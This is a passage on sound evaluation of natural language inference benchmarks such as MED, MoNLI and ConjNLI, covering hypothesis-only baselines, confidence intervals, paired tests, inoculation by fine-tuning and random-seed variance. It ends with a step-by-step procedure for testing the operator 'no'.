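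| Rule | Single items right (%) | Matched pairs right (%) | Whole sets of four right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "entailment" | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat every position as upward | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat every position as downward | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer "non-entailment" if the sentence has "no", otherwise "entailment" | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Guess | 50 | 25 | 6 |
| Work out the direction from the operator | 100 | 100 | 100 |

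Swapping the premise and hypothesis, as MED and MoNLI do, is not enough to expose a preference for one direction, because a model that always applies the downward rule answers both orders correctly wherever the position is downward. The tests that replaced "few" with "a few" and "and" with "either ... or" came closer to exposing it, because they changed the operator and checked whether the model's answer changed too.

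On MoNLI, BERT gets 94.4% of the items without "not" right and 2.2% of the items with it. Its overall accuracy is 53%, which looks like guessing. If each item with "not" were paired with the same item without it, BERT could get both items right in at most 2.2% of the pairs. Such pairs would be easy to make by removing "not" from the negated items that Geiger and colleagues wrote.

### What a hypothesis-only baseline can rule out

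In the four poodle items, each hypothesis occurs once with each label, so a model given only the hypothesis must get exactly half of them right. MED and ConjNLI don't have this safeguard, so the evidence that they lack hypothesis cues comes from hypothesis-only baselines.

Researchers normally train a hypothesis-only baseline on hypotheses from the dataset they want to check. MED instead trained its baselines on MNLI, with or without HELP, so they can miss cues specific to MED's own hypotheses. ConjNLI's baseline has the same limitation.

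ConjNLI's baseline scored 35.15%. This was almost certainly on the 623 development items, because 219 correct answers out of 623 give that figure and no whole number out of 1,000 does. Always answering "neutral" would have scored 45.1%. The baseline hadn't learned which label is most common, so its low score doesn't rule out subtler patterns.

MED's hypothesis-only baseline is more worrying. After training on MNLI, it scored 24.4%, which is far below chance. Reversing all its answers would give 75.6%, higher than the 71.6% that BERT scored after training on HELP, even though BERT saw both sentences. A model trained on part of MED could probably learn to use the cues in the hypotheses, unless Yanaka and colleagues scored the baseline's "contradiction" answers differently from those of other models.

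A baseline can miss cues even when it is trained on the right data. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* with altered versions of SNLI. In one version, they added a code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis. Code word A in the premise meant entailment if the hypothesis had B, neutral if it had D and contradiction if it had F. Neither sentence alone revealed the label, but a model that saw both could get every item right without understanding either.

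A milder case occurs in the original SNLI. A hypothesis-only BERT model scored 70.1%, and adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. For example, the noun "camera" helped the model predict that "The young boy is crying" is a contradiction, because children in photo captions usually smile at cameras.

A high hypothesis-only score is also easy to overinterpret, because it shows only that a model could have ignored the premise. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) describes an experiment in which the context was edited so that models relying on part of the input would fail. Models given the full input got most of these items right. Finding out whether a model ignored the premise requires a test in which the premise changes the answer.

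### How large does a difference have to be?

A test score is an estimate of how well a model would do on all items of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy s on n independent items as

√[s(1 − s) / n]

and the 95% confidence interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. RoBERTa's 65.5% on ConjNLI's 1,000 test items has a standard error of 1.5 points, so the margin is about 3 points either way.

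Iterative fine-tuning raised this score by 2.4 points, to 67.9%. Both versions answered the same items, so the gain can be checked with a paired test, which uses only the items that one version got right and the other got wrong. This test is more sensitive than one that treats the scores as coming from different items. That test would have a margin of error of about 4 points, and the gain could easily be luck. If the paired test used 80 items, with 52 newly right and 28 newly wrong, the margin would be 1.8 points and the gain would be convincing. With 200 items, split 112 to 88, the margin would be 2.8 points and the gain would not be convincing. The dividing line is at about 150 items. Saha and colleagues don't report the number, so we can't tell whether the gain is convincing.

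Even a paired test can't distinguish a small gain from chance on a very small slice. Yanaka and colleagues report that training on HELP raised BERT's accuracy on 80 FraCaS problems from 65.0% to 68.8%, a gain of three problems. In the most favorable case, BERT got three more right and none newly wrong. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way one time in four. At least six changes, all in one direction, are needed to bring that probability below 5%.

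Some of MED's slices are also so small that a few items can change accuracy noticeably. BERT's improvement on upward conditionals, from 51.7% to 62.1%, comes from three items out of 29. Its improvement on non-monotone "or" items, from 10% to 15%, comes from one item out of 20. A model that got 12 of TaxiNLI's 19 taxonomic items right would score 63%, with a confidence interval of roughly 38% to 84%, which is too wide to support any claim about taxonomic reasoning.

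The formula also assumes that the items are independent, which they often aren't. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. ConTRoL has about four hypotheses per passage, so its true margins are probably wider than the formula gives. Templates can make the problem much worse. For a score of 68.2% on the 363,000 items of LoNLI, the template-based set by Tarunesh and colleagues, the formula gives a margin of 0.15 points. If a model got either all or none of each template's items right, the effective sample size would be 363, the number of templates, and the margin would be 4.8 points. The true margin is in between, because models get some templates partly right.

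Testing many models or slices also makes it likely that some differences will look real by chance. Six models make 15 pairs. If the models were equally good and the comparisons independent, the chance of at least one false difference at the usual 5% threshold would be 54%. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six models on 1,497 questions and concluded that claims about their ranking hold up only if the analysis pairs the models' answers to each question and corrects for the number of comparisons.

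### What a little training on the test can show

Suppose a model does badly on a carefully built test, and the difference is too large to be luck. The model may be unable to learn the inference, or its training data may have contained too few examples. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell these apart: train the model on a small number of examples from the new test, then score it again on both the new test and its original one. They distinguish three outcomes:

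1. The model now does well on both tests. The original training data probably lacked such examples.
2. Neither score changes. The model probably can't learn the inference, at least from that many examples.
3. The score on the original test falls. The two datasets conflict in some way, for example because they have different cues or a different mix of labels.

"Inoculation by Fine-Tuning" tested whether models could learn to handle altered MNLI items after fine-tuning on a few of them. One test set added "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, which misled models that treat "not" as a sign of contradiction. After fine-tuning on 100 examples from this set, ESIM closed over 90% of the gap between its scores on the set and on MNLI, and its MNLI accuracy fell little. Fine-tuning on misspelled items barely improved its accuracy on misspelled text.

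A set on numerical reasoning led to the third outcome. ESIM closed the accuracy gap completely after training on 100 examples, but its MNLI score fell. It is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few examples, and three simple rules scored over 80% on this set. For instance, 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were neutral.

The first outcome can also be misleading. In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on inferences about numbers, such as inferring "more than 2 years" from "more than 7 years". With enough examples, it did very well on new sentences with numbers from the same range, which would suggest that it had only lacked training data. But when all the training numbers were between 30 and 49, BERT stayed below 70% on numbers from 60 to 79, even after 20,000 examples. There are only 400 ordered pairs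 of numbers from 30 to 49, so BERT could have memorised which number in each pair was larger.

Sentence structure also affected accuracy in some cases. Rozen and colleagues trained BERT to infer "I baked a cake for him" from "I baked him a cake". The model could make the same inference with verbs that weren't in its training data, but it was less accurate on complicated sentences if it had been trained only on simple ones.

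Training on a test's own pattern is informative only if the final test differs from the training examples in a way that matters for the inference. MoNLI's split by noun meets this condition for word relations but not for negation. The templated "and" examples barely meet it because they only used new names in the same few patterns.

A failure to improve is also hard to interpret, because the training examples may be too few or have wrong labels. About three in ten of the rule-labelled pairs for ConjNLI are mislabelled.

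### Random seeds

A result can also depend on chance in training. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on MNLI ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, but accuracy on HANS items that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66.2%. If two models are each trained only once, a 60-point difference between them on such items could therefore come from the seed alone.

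Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, traced this instability to items that are too similar. The variance of a model's accuracy over random seeds is the sum of each item's own variance and the covariances between items, divided by the square of the number of items. On sets with many similar items, the covariances make up most of the variance. After adjusting for dataset size, the largest spread was 27 times that on MNLI. Choosing the run with the best MNLI score doesn't solve the problem, because MNLI scores were only weakly related to scores on many of the specialised sets.

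Scores on ConjNLI hardly vary between seeds, so the 2.4-point gain from iterative fine-tuning is probably not due to the seed, but it could still be due to the choice of test items.

Yanaka and colleagues don't report MED results over several seeds. BERT's failure on downward items is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run, since RoBERTa failed in the same way and BERT did even worse on negated MoNLI items. Smaller changes, such as the rise from 15.8% to 20.0% on downward conditionals, could be due to chance.

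### Prompts and labels

Large language models are usually tested on these benchmarks without fine-tuning, but their scores still vary. According to *evalci* (2026), one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models, because the model samples its answers at random. Averaging several answers per item reduces this noise. In Miller's worked example, using four answers per item instead of one halves the variance, but no number of answers could cut it by more than two thirds, because the choice of items also causes variation.

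The wording of the prompt can also affect accuracy, so it makes sense to try several wordings, but rewording a question doesn't create a new item. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recommends treating all versions of a question as one unit when estimating the error. If a model answers 200 items in five wordings each and scores 70%, treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives a margin of error of 2.8 points. If the wording makes no difference to the model's answers, the true margin is 6.4 points.

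The way researchers map answers to labels can affect accuracy more than either reasoning or surface cues. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports results for ten language models on sentence pairs about category theory. Llama-3 labelled 48% of the neutral pairs correctly and called another 35% contradictions. Those 35% would be errors under HELP's scoring but correct under MED's, so the same answers would score 48% under HELP's and 83% under MED's.

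### New and altered items

New items can't have leaked into a model's training data, and altered items show whether its answers change when they should. In the 2026 test with negated questions, the answers often stayed the same when they should have changed.

*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) introduces a program that generates consistency tests from databases of facts. One test requires a model to accept exactly one of "A golden retriever is a dog" and its negation. Another checks whether a model that accepts one statement also accepts what follows from it. Such tests can detect contradictory answers even if nobody knows the right answer, but a model can pass the negation test by getting both statements wrong.

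Models can also be consistent without understanding the words involved. *Differentiable Fuzzy Inference Layer* (2026) describes a component for language models designed to keep judgements of quantity in the right order. On 200 sentence pairs, a model with this component was consistent 96.4% of the time, compared with 90.9% for an ordinary fine-tuned classifier. It did better in 18 of 21 training runs, so the random seed doesn't explain the difference. But every run used the same 200 pairs, and the 5.5-point difference is equivalent to only 11 of them, so the result is less certain for new sentences. On 40 sentences with expressions such as "vast majority", both models performed near chance.

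### A procedure for testing one operator

A sound test of "no" could go as follows:

1. **Choose a contrasting operator.** "Some" fits the same sentences as "no" and has the opposite direction. For operators such as "few", avoid positions where semanticists disagree about the direction.
2. **Write at least 200 sets of four**, like the one about poodles, with varied sentences. Use the same nouns at different levels, so that "dogs" is the middle term in one set, the specific term in another and the general term in a third. Otherwise the premise alone could give away the label.
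3. **Add sets in which "no" doesn't affect the noun**, such as "Some dogs that saw no cats barked". A model that reverses its answer whenever it sees "no" will fail these.
4. **Have people judge every item** without seeing the intended label. Keep the items on which they disagree and report them separately.
5. **Train hypothesis-only and premise-only models** on some of the sets and test them on others. If either does better than chance, revise the items.
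6. **Fix the prompts and labels before testing.** Use several wordings and ask only whether the hypothesis must be true. For fine-tuned models, use at least ten seeds.
7. **Give credit only for whole sets.** With 200 sets and a score of 80%, the margin is about 5.5 points. Compare models with a paired test on the same sets.
8. **If a model fails, train it on a few hundred other sets** and test it on nouns and sentence structures it hasn't seen. Check its score on the original task as well.
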